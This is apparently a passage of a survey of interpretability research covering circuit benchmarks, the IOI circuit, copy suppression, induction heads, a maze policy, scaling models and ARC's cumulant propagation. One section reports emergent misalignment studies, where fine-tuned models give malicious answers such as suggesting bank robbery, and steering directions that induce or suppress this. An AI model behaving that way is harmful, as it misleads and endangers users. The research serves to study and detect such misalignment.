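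One way to prevent the mapping from solving the task itself is to allow only simple mappings, such as a single direction in the network's activity. This assumes that the network represents its variables simply, which may be false. Testing on new inputs detects a mapping that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned the task. Comparing the same mapping on the trained network and on one with random weights is more informative. If it works equally well on both, its success is not evidence about what the trained network learned.

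### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make methods easier to compare. The benchmark uses four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. Its two tracks cover methods for finding circuits and methods for finding variables.

For the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. If $F(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

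$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-F(k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does on the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures any difference between the circuit and the full model, so lower is better.

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose method A reaches a faithfulness of 1 with 1% of the connections and stays there, while method B stays at 0 until 10% and then jumps to 1.5. A has a CPR of 0.99 and a CMD of 0.01, while B has a CPR of 1.35 and a CMD of 0.55. B has the better CPR because its circuits support the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that reduce support for that answer, such as the negative name movers. CMD is therefore the better score for judging how well a circuit explains what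 the model does.

The benchmark held a community round in 2025, described by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. These are some of the CMD scores:

| Task and model | Random | Best earlier method | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Simple multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
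| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | No entry |

There is little room for improvement on IOI, but the other two tasks are harder. The entry with the highest CPR for IOI in GPT-2 scored 2.43, so on average its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. In the track for finding variables, one team improved substantially by using non-linear mappings. Given the problem with flexible mappings, some of that gain could come from the mapping rather than from a better account of the network.

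Later results come from separate studies that use different competitors and measures, so they don't establish an overall leader. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD for Llama-3.1 on three tasks and the second best on the other two, but it compares RelP with the benchmark's original methods, not with the 2025 entries. Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed a method that learns which sets of parts to remove together. On the benchmark's public test data, it beat the circuits from another 2026 method, Matryoshka Attribution, on CMD and kill. It also did better on a measure they call *net*, a circuit's kill score on its own task minus its average kill score on other tasks.

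Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticise how the benchmark treats size. CPR and CMD give the range from 1% to 2% of the model the same weight as the range from 50% to 51%, even though almost any method does well at the larger size. If method C needs twice as many connections as method A to reach a faithfulness of 1, its CMD is 0.02 instead of 0.01. Because the goal is usually to find a small circuit, they propose the *circuit recognition score*, which gives more weight to small circuits.

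A more basic limitation is that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary trained model, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes. Researchers can instead compile a known program into a transformer's weights and train a second transformer to compute in the same way. The study tried this with 30 programs, and only 8 of the resulting models passed its checks. Such models can test whether a method recovers a known circuit, but a method that succeeds on them may not work on models trained on ordinary text.

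### Judging the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for IOI has been tested more thoroughly than most. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as GPT-2 small, which earlier studies had mostly neglected to check. They gave the circuit and the model a choice between the two names and counted how often both chose the same one.

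| Test | Result | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, mean ablation | 0.956 | Passes |
| Faithfulness, resample ablation | 0.644 | Doubtful |
| Same choice when the model is right, mean ablation | 99.5% | Passes |
| Same choice when the model is wrong, mean ablation | 15.2% | Fails |
| Completeness when the name movers are removed | Gap of 0.30, from a lead of 2.57 | Partly passes |
| Minimality | The choice of eight backups was arbitrary | Doubtful |
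| Specificity | 78% of heads shared with another task in GPT-2 Medium | Probably fails |

The completeness result is from Gong and colleagues. The specificity figure is indirect, because Li and Subramani cite it from earlier work on a larger model. The other task was to name the colour of an object, and its circuit may share heads with the IOI circuit because both tasks involve copying a word from the prompt. That would make the heads reusable, but removing them would be a poor way to target IOI alone.

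The most revealing failure is that the circuit does not reproduce most of GPT-2 small's errors. When choosing between two names, the circuit gave the right one on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. It is better at the task than the model it is meant to explain. This barely affects average faithfulness, because the model is wrong on fewer than 1% of prompts.

One objection is that the model only narrowly prefers its wrong answers, so any small difference could reverse them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by an equally small margin. The circuit still reproduced the correct answers more often than the errors. Automatic methods didn't solve the problem either. An EAP-IG circuit with a fifth of the model's connections, chosen to match the model's full output distribution, reproduced only 41.7% of the errors.

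The missing errors depended on heads outside the circuit. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to restore at particular word positions and selected 63 additions. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. The larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of these errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit. Agreement on the model's correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind did worse, as did raising the score of the repeated name.

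In one traced case, the model answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The restored heads changed where the S-inhibition heads and name movers attended, which was enough to produce the wrong name. The original circuit includes the heads that produced the final answer but leaves out some of the context that led to the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues' circuit is therefore a good explanation of how GPT-2 small usually chooses the right name in these sentence templates. Explaining why the model sometimes chooses the wrong name requires the larger circuit, and even that misses a quarter of the errors.

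## Establishing what a part does across all inputs

The experiments on the Mary sentence show what GPT-2 small's heads do when the prompt is about two people and a gift, but such prompts are a tiny fraction of the text a language model processes. A head that lowers the score for "Mary" might be specialised for names, or it might do something more general that happens to suppress names on these prompts. To find out, researchers have to study the head on ordinary text, describe when it acts and what it does, and measure how much of its effect that description explains. Even then, knowing what one head tends to do isn't enough to predict the network's output, because other parts may outweigh it.

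### A head that suppresses copying

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10, one of the two heads that lower the logit of the right name in the Mary sentence. They claim that the head has one main role on all kinds of text. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts predict a second "love". The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

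They first looked at where the head matters most. Using OpenWebText, a copy of the kind of web pages GPT-2 learned from, they replaced the head's output with its average and recorded how much the loss rose on each token. The top 5% of tokens accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In a sample of these, 80% met all of the following conditions:

1. The model's ten most likely next tokens, as read from the stream just before the head, included one that had already appeared.
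2. That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
3. It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

These examples were chosen for their large effects, so McDougall and colleagues also examined the weights, which don't depend on a choice of text. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its logit one of the ten that the head lowers most. When the stream contains a prediction of a given token, that same token is the best match for the head's attention in 95.7% of cases. The tokens that the head doesn't suppress are mostly function words such as "of" and "the".

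Their most informative test removes everything the head does except the claimed mechanism. Of the words the head reads from, they kept only the 5% that the model was most strongly predicting at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. Of what the head writes for each remaining word, they kept only the part that lowers that word's own logit. If $\pi$ is the intact model's output distribution, $\pi_{\text{claim}}$ the distribution when only the claimed mechanism is left, and $\pi_{\text{mean}}$ the distribution when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect, then

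$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{claim}})}}{\overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mean}})}}$$

where the bars are averages over the text. The result was 76.9%. This doesn't mean that the head suppresses copying on 76.9% of inputs. It means that if removing the head moves the output by 0.100 on average, removing everything but copy suppression moves it by only about 0.023. Inputs where the head has a large effect count for more in this average, and they are also the ones the claim covers best. In the top hundredth of the text, the share was 88.1%.

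The share is only 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss on each token. It rises to 82% when measured by the net change in loss, because increases on some tokens cancel decreases on others. This cancellation is considerable, since the head makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. Part of the gap between 76.9% and 45% arises because the KL divergence barely changes when the probability of a very unlikely token changes, even if that token turns out to be the right one.

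The head's attention is also harder to explain than the 95.7% suggests. McDougall and colleagues recomputed its attention using only how strongly the stream predicted each earlier word, and this preserved just 25% of the head's effect. The figure rose to 61% when they also counted related words (such as "prison" and "prisons") and fitted two extra numbers for every token. Something else in the stream also affects the head's attention, and they don't know what it represents. They say they have not explained exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

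The wider study still changes how we should interpret the negative name movers. Of all GPT-2 small's heads, the head it examined pushes hardest against both the right name in the Mary sentence and the continuation of a repeated sequence of random tokens, which contains no names. Its role also explains some self-repair, because once the name movers are removed, fewer parts predict "Mary" and there is less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair by later heads to the two negative heads.

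It remains unclear why training produces such a head. Removing its direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which supports the earlier speculation that negative heads restrain the model's confidence. But McDougall and colleagues warn that this restraint may be a side effect, and the head could have formed because early layers copy words too readily. The evidence from other models is thinner. In GPT-2 Medium, the weight test identified two of the three heads that push hardest against the right name, and copy suppression was weaker in the Pythia models.

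### Induction heads and learning from context

Induction heads continue patterns that have appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later another "Mrs". A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position after the first "Mrs" contains the information that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses this information to attend to that position, and raises the logit of the token there, the beginning of "Dursley". The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify the heads by running the model on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again.

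They also made a much broader claim, that induction heads might be responsible for most *in-context learning* in transformers of any size. By this they mean that a model predicts later words in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it by the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, which in terms of the average losses $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ is

$$L_{50} - L_{500}$$

In models with more than one layer, this number rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. Induction heads appeared during the same period. Neither change happened in one-layer models, because an induction head needs a head in an earlier layer to prepare the record it searches for.

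Olsson and colleagues tested the connection by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it, so that a single layer could match a repeated pattern. One-layer models then showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier.

The models' new mistakes also fit the mechanism. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the change made a model better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

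The evidence was strongest for small models because Olsson and colleagues could remove the heads only in those. In small models without MLP blocks, removing them eliminated almost all of the in-context learning, which in such a model has to be a sum of what its heads contribute. When a model also has MLP blocks, some of its in-context learning may come from interactions between the blocks and the heads, so the same experiment is less decisive. Olsson and colleagues removed no heads from their largest models. Their only evidence there was that the two changes coincided, and they had saved only about 15 snapshots of training to compare. The two changes could also have had a common cause. For example, the models might have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

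Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, later explained how such a head forms in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length. These results support the mechanism, but they are not evidence of how much a large model relies on it.

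### Heads that represent the task

In-context learning often refers instead to performing a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. A prompt might give ten English words with their French translations, then an eleventh English word for the model to translate. Some heads seem to output a summary of the task. Researchers average each of these heads' outputs over many such prompts, then sum the averages to get a *function vector*. Adding this vector to the stream can make a model perform the task on a prompt without useful examples.

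Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. To score a head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over correct prompts for that task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

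$$S(a) = p(y \mid \text{shuffled},\; a \leftarrow \bar a_{\text{task}}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled})$$

The top 2% of heads by this score hardly overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads. In seven models, no head was on both lists. But the two properties are correlated, and a typical function-vector head still scored higher on induction than about 90–95% of the model's heads. An experiment that removes induction heads may therefore also remove heads that partly represent the task.

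Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects by removing heads of one kind while keeping the top heads of the other. They tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads.

| Heads replaced by averages | Accuracy after ten examples | Improvement from the 50th to the 500th token |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, keeping the top function-vector heads | Falls about as much as with random heads in models above 1 billion weights | Falls more, except in the smallest models |
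| Function-vector heads, keeping the top induction heads | Falls much more, especially in larger models | Falls less, except in the smallest models |

Olsson and colleagues' claim is thus better supported for the quantity they measured than for learning from examples, which many readers took it to cover. Even for their own quantity, the difference between the two kinds of head shrank as the models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads, which fits poorly with the earlier results for small models. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Yin and Steinhardt left in place any induction head that also scored highly for function vectors.

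A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads became strong only from about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector head become an induction head. They suggest that induction helps models develop the more abstract mechanism, but note that some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads.

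Induction heads are still necessary for tasks closer to copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all the induction heads made models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predict artificial sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

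### The wider community of heads

Scoring heads one at a time may also miss parts of the copying mechanism. Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped GPT-2 small's heads using only their weights, without choosing any behaviour. If $W$ is the matrix with which one head writes to the stream and $R$ is a matrix with which a later head reads from it, the strength of the connection is

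$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is high when the later head is sensitive to the directions in which the earlier one mostly writes. A clustering algorithm divided the strongest connections into five communities. One of these, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's known induction heads.

To measure copying, he gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and calculated how much lower the loss was on the second pass. He then fixed what the chosen heads read at its average value:

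| Heads fixed | Share of the copying gain lost |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Whole community of 30, including those five | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers (median of five sets) | 1.9% |

Nearly two fifths of the copying therefore survives without the five heads that define induction, and most of that depends on the other 25. Wang concludes that these 25 are backups, since each has almost no effect alone. But the table doesn't establish this, because 25 small effects could also add up to the missing 34 percentage points. Fixing the 25 while leaving the five intact would distinguish the two cases, since copying would barely fall if the 25 were only backups.

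This experiment tested literal copying of random tokens, so it doesn't conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's results on learning tasks from examples. Wang also looked for a few directions in the stream that copying depends on. Deleting two directions removed 82–96% of the copying gain in six models. But those directions matter for more than copying, because deleting them also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.6 in GPT-2 small and 8.6 in Pythia-6.9B.

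### Competing tendencies in a maze

A network that chooses actions makes it easier to see how tendencies lead to behaviour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 15 layers and 3.5 million weights that steers an agent through mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

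Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some square, fitted a logistic regression to 80% of them, and tested it on the rest. The regression used only three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the splitting point to the cheese, and the number of steps from the splitting point to the cheese. It was right 82.4% of the time. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the regression eliminated a little over a third of the errors.

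The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps to reach it. An agent that only compared the lengths of routes would ignore that distance. Mini and colleagues infer that the agent is drawn more strongly to cheese that is close by in the image, even when walls make the route long.

So far this predicts the network's behaviour without looking inside it. To find the parts involved, they examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They picked out by eye 11 channels with high values where the cheese was, then replaced these channels' values with values from another maze. The most likely action at the splitting point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.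 The 11% suggests that the channels carry a little information besides the position of the cheese.

Editing the channels can redirect the agent. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often made it walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of the $n$ moves along the direct path to a target square, and calculated their geometric mean:

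$$\left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average per move was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 for the edit to all 11 channels. At exactly those values, the agent would follow a ten-move path without a detour only 1% of the time with the single edit and 3% with the other. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

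Mini and colleagues calculated a vector from the difference in activity with and without the cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it didn't make the agent more likely to do so. Adding a similar vector for the corner strengthened the pull towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken the pull. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects. An analyst who had tested each vector in only one direction would have guessed wrong about the other direction.

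### Misconduct that spreads after narrow training

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples after its main training, can change its behaviour far beyond those examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that was fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance and suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

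Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, looked for the internal change behind this. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 questions likely to bring out misconduct, and compare each feature's average activity.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
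3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activity and see which ones produce the most misconduct, while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.
4. Subtract the same directions in the fine-tuned models and see whether the misconduct declines.

Of the ten features that stood out, the most effective was one the researchers named the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned versions. It was active in all the misaligned models they examined. The average increase in its activation, even on a single question, was enough to separate the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their collection. In some cases it served as a warning before a model's sampled answers showed any misconduct.

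Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar result without an autoencoder. They took a fine-tuned model's average activity at a single layer on misaligned answers and subtracted its average on aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the ordinary chat model misaligned it, and removing the direction from the fine-tuned model realigned it. Removing a direction found in one fine-tuned version of Qwen-14B also reduced misalignment in versions fine-tuned on other data.

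That makes the direction a good candidate for a general tendency, but it isn't the whole mechanism. Soligo and colleagues also fine-tuned a model through a *rank-1 adapter*, a minimal addition to a weight matrix that can write along only one direction. The adapter learned a direction almost perpendicular to the one they had calculated (cosine similarity 0.04), which is evidence against a single misalignment direction. However, they found that the two directions have converging effects in later layers. Several different changes to the model may therefore act through the direction that controls the behaviour, and finding that direction doesn't reveal how fine-tuning leads to it.

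According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a model can learn to misbehave only on the subject of its training data if training includes a KL penalty. A separate direction represents this narrow solution. The general solution, in which the model misbehaves on other subjects too, achieves a lower loss and is more stable, which would explain why training usually finds it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning moves the model's activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in similar directions.

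In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the rate of broad misconduct depended on adapter rank and model size. In a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, misconduct was most common with a rank-1 adapter and fell almost to zero as the rank rose to 64. Activity along the persona direction fell too. One interpretation is that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding separately, so it uses a persona the model already has. But in models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the rate stayed at about 2% or less at every rank.

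*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering Qwen3.5-27B caused the most misconduct at moderate strength, since stronger steering made the text degenerate. Steering at layers 24–25 caused almost none. A few directions dominated the effect, but adding more directions kept increasing misconduct.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is the most sceptical of these studies. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had reported that a few hundred harmless examples could restore a misaligned model. The new experiments also showed rapid recovery at first, but this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the lengths were equalised, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The study found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the change. Assuming that a direction found after one fine-tuning run will reliably indicate misalignment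 after another is therefore risky, although the study doesn't overturn the steering results for GPT-4o.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to the whole approach on the grounds that these explanations rely on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal representations. It instead examines how similar the fine-tuning data are to what the base model already represents. The objection is partly justified for labels such as "toxic persona", which depend on how someone interprets the texts that activate a feature, but it is weaker for the interventions, because their effect on the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the label.

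The steering experiments show that a direction can produce misconduct and that subtracting it can prevent misconduct. They don't show how much of the misconduct passes through these directions, because a strong enough push against misconduct might work whatever had caused it. A closer equivalent of the copy-suppression test would undo everything fine-tuning did to the model's activity except the change along the chosen direction, and then count the malicious answers that remain.

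### How well each tendency predicts new cases

These studies measure success so differently that we can't rank their percentages, but we can compare what each stated tendency lets us predict.

| Stated tendency | New cases | Success | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head lowers words that earlier parts want to copy | Ordinary web text | Covers 76.9% of the head's direct effect by KL divergence, 45% by absolute change in loss | When the head acts, and how strongly |
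| Induction heads continue repeated sequences | Random tokens | Removing five heads costs 60.8% of the copying | Other heads that support copying |
| Induction heads drive learning from examples | Tasks not used to select the heads | Poor in models above 1 billion weights | Function-vector heads matter more |
| The agent goes for cheese when it is near, otherwise for the corner | Unseen mazes | 82.4% right, against 71.4% for a constant guess | Nearly one choice in five |
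| A persona direction promotes misconduct | Other fine-tuned models | Separated misaligned from aligned versions of GPT-4o | Which answers will be malicious, and whether the direction is stable |

The claim about copying random tokens generalises furthest beyond the data that suggested it, because the rule doesn't mention particular tokens. But when researchers extended the claim to a different ability with the same name, the same heads were a poor guide. Any report of a tendency should therefore state the inputs and the measure used to test it.

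Only the maze study predicts a choice between two competing tendencies on new inputs, and its regression uses distances in the maze instead of activity in the network. A more demanding test would use the activity of the 11 channels, and of whatever parts direct the route towards the corner, to forecast the route in a new maze. The equivalent test for misconduct would use a model's activity on a new question to forecast whether its answer will be malicious.

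## Calculating average behaviour from statistics of the parts

To measure what a head or a direction tends to do, researchers ran the network on thousands of inputs and averaged the results. A good enough account of the parts should sometimes let researchers calculate the average instead. The quantisation model calculates a language model's average loss using only how often the model needs each of its skills. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, tries to calculate a network's average output from its weights.

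### Abrupt skills and a smooth total

As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of their size. Particular abilities often appear suddenly, as induction heads do during training. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, reconcile the two observations by supposing that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which they call *quanta*. The model makes three assumptions:

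1. A network learns separate skills, and it either has a skill or lacks it.
2. It learns the most useful skills first.
3. The frequency with which inputs call for a skill falls as a power law. If $k$ is the skill's rank, the frequency is $p_k = k^{-(a+1)}/Z$, where $a$ is positive and $Z$ makes the frequencies add up to 1.

To keep the derivation simple, suppose that each input needs exactly one skill. The loss on that input is $b$ if the network lacks the skill and a smaller number $c$ if it has it. After the network has learned the $n$ most used skills, its average loss is

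$$L_n = c\sum_{k\le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = c + (b-c)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

The loss above the minimum $c$ therefore depends only on how often inputs call for a skill the network lacks. For large $n$, an integral approximates this sum well:

$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{1}{Z}\int_n^\infty x^{-(a+1)}\,dx = \frac{n^{-a}}{aZ}$$

So the excess loss falls as $n^{-a}$. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, $n$ is proportional to model size, so the excess loss falls as the same power of model size.

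With $a = 1$, the shares are as follows:

| Skills learned | Inputs that need a skill the network lacks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

When the network learns the eleventh skill, the loss drops abruptly from $b$ to $c$ on the inputs that need it. But these are only 0.5% of all inputs, so the average loss hardly changes. The average looks smooth over training because it combines many small drops that happen at different times.

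### Evidence and rival accounts

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They then used the gradients of language models to sort the models' behaviour into skills automatically, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow a power law, with an exponent that matches how the models' loss scales. Measuring these frequencies is a better test than checking the shape of the loss curve, which other mechanisms could also produce. However, the frequencies depend on how the sorting method divides behaviour into skills.

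The model predicts progress during training less accurately. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, learning $n$ skills takes a number of steps proportional to $n^{a+1}$, and the excess loss is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power $-a/(a+1)$. With $a = 1$, training ten times as long reduces the excess loss by a factor of 3.2. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantisation model accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, so real networks usually improve faster during training than the model predicts.

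The same study proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another, taking about the same time for each. The exponent for training steps is then $a$, the same as for size, and ten times as much training reduces the excess loss by a factor of 10. The study doesn't claim that this fully describes scaling. When frequencies fall as $1/k$, so that $a = 0$, both models predict an exponent of zero for model size, which clearly disagrees with observations. The study's third model, "Geometry", gives more realistic exponents in that case.

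A power law may not require power-law frequencies. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) models learning a new skill as crossing a barrier, with barrier heights that follow an exponential distribution. Suppose that crossing a barrier of height $E$ takes time $e^E$, and that a share $e^{-\lambda E}$ of barriers are higher than $E$. The barriers still uncrossed at time $t$ are those higher than $\ln t$, and their share is $t^{-\lambda}$, which is a power law. Networks still tend to learn useful skills first, so it is hard to tell the two accounts apart using only the total loss.

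The quantisation model explains average behaviour from the number of skills and how often inputs need them. It would give the same result whatever circuits carried out those skills, so it doesn't identify the heads or neurons behind any of them.

### The presumption of independence

ARC starts from the weights of a particular network. The usual way to estimate the network's average output is to run it on $N$ random inputs, which gives a mean squared error proportional to $1/N$. This works badly for rare events, because a million runs will almost certainly miss an output that occurs once in a billion inputs. ARC cares about such cases because a model might behave dangerously only in situations that never come up in testing.

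ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how a network's structure can help in estimating the probability of a rare event. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and that an analyst can tell from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. The analyst can estimate the three probabilities from about three million samples, whereas seeing the catastrophe itself would take around $10^{18}$.

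The *presumption of independence* means treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then correcting the estimate. Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers. A number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$. If neighbouring numbers were independent, there would be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, which most mathematicians believe but nobody has proved. The same argument wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs that differ by 1. It has to be corrected because one number in each such pair is even, and 2 is the only even prime.

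ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it is derived from the structure of the computation, without assuming that unseen cases resemble the ones already checked. ARC has not formally defined the term. Suppose a function has about a million possible inputs, a rough argument suggests that its average is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at about 0.0001, because it changes the estimate only for the 100 inputs checked and keeps 0 for the rest. To reach an estimate of 1, it would need an explanation of why the function always outputs 1.

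### What goes wrong when units are correlated

Two units are enough to show the error that the presumption can cause. Let each unit apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to an input with a standard normal distribution. The average output of one unit is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{x\,e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

If the units are independent, their product averages $0.399^2 \approx 0.159$. If they are identical, their product is one unit's square, which averages 0.5, because the square of a standard normal variable averages 1 and ReLU removes the half that comes from negative inputs.

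| Correlation between the two inputs | Average product | Error from presuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.304 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.341 |

This matters when another unit takes both outputs as input. Suppose a unit in the next layer applies ReLU to the first output minus the second. If the first two units are identical, the difference is always 0, and so is the new unit's output. An analyst who assumed the two outputs were independent would calculate that the difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. Treating the difference as normally distributed would then give an average output of $0.399 \times \sqrt{0.682} \approx 0.329$ instead of the correct value of 0.

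Some error remains even if the units are independent, because the difference isn't normally distributed (both units are at zero a quarter of the time). The exact answer in that case is 0.282. To correct the error, the analyst needs further statistics about the shape of the distribution.

### Cumulant propagation

*Cumulants* provide these statistics. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. For two quantities,

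$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa[X]\,\kappa[Y] + \kappa[X,Y]$$

where $\kappa$ stands for a cumulant. Presuming independence means setting the last term to zero, and for the identical units that term is 0.341. Higher orders add connections among three or more units, much as interaction expansions do for removals. In the example with independent units, including the fourth-order cumulant moves the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, about a third of the way to the exact answer.

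*Cumulant propagation*, which ARC introduced in 2022, carries these statistics through a network without running it on any input. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply it to networks made only of fully connected layers:

1. Choose the highest order $K$ of cumulants to track.
2. Start with the inputs, which are independent standard normal variables. Their variances are 1 and all their other cumulants are 0.
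3. At each weight matrix, calculate the new cumulants exactly. If the means are $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$, the matrix $W$ turns them into $W\mu$ and $W\Sigma W^\top$. Higher orders use more copies of $W$.
4. At each ReLU, approximate the new cumulants by replacing ReLU with the first few terms of a series of polynomials.
5. Repeat the last two steps for every layer, and report the means of the outputs.

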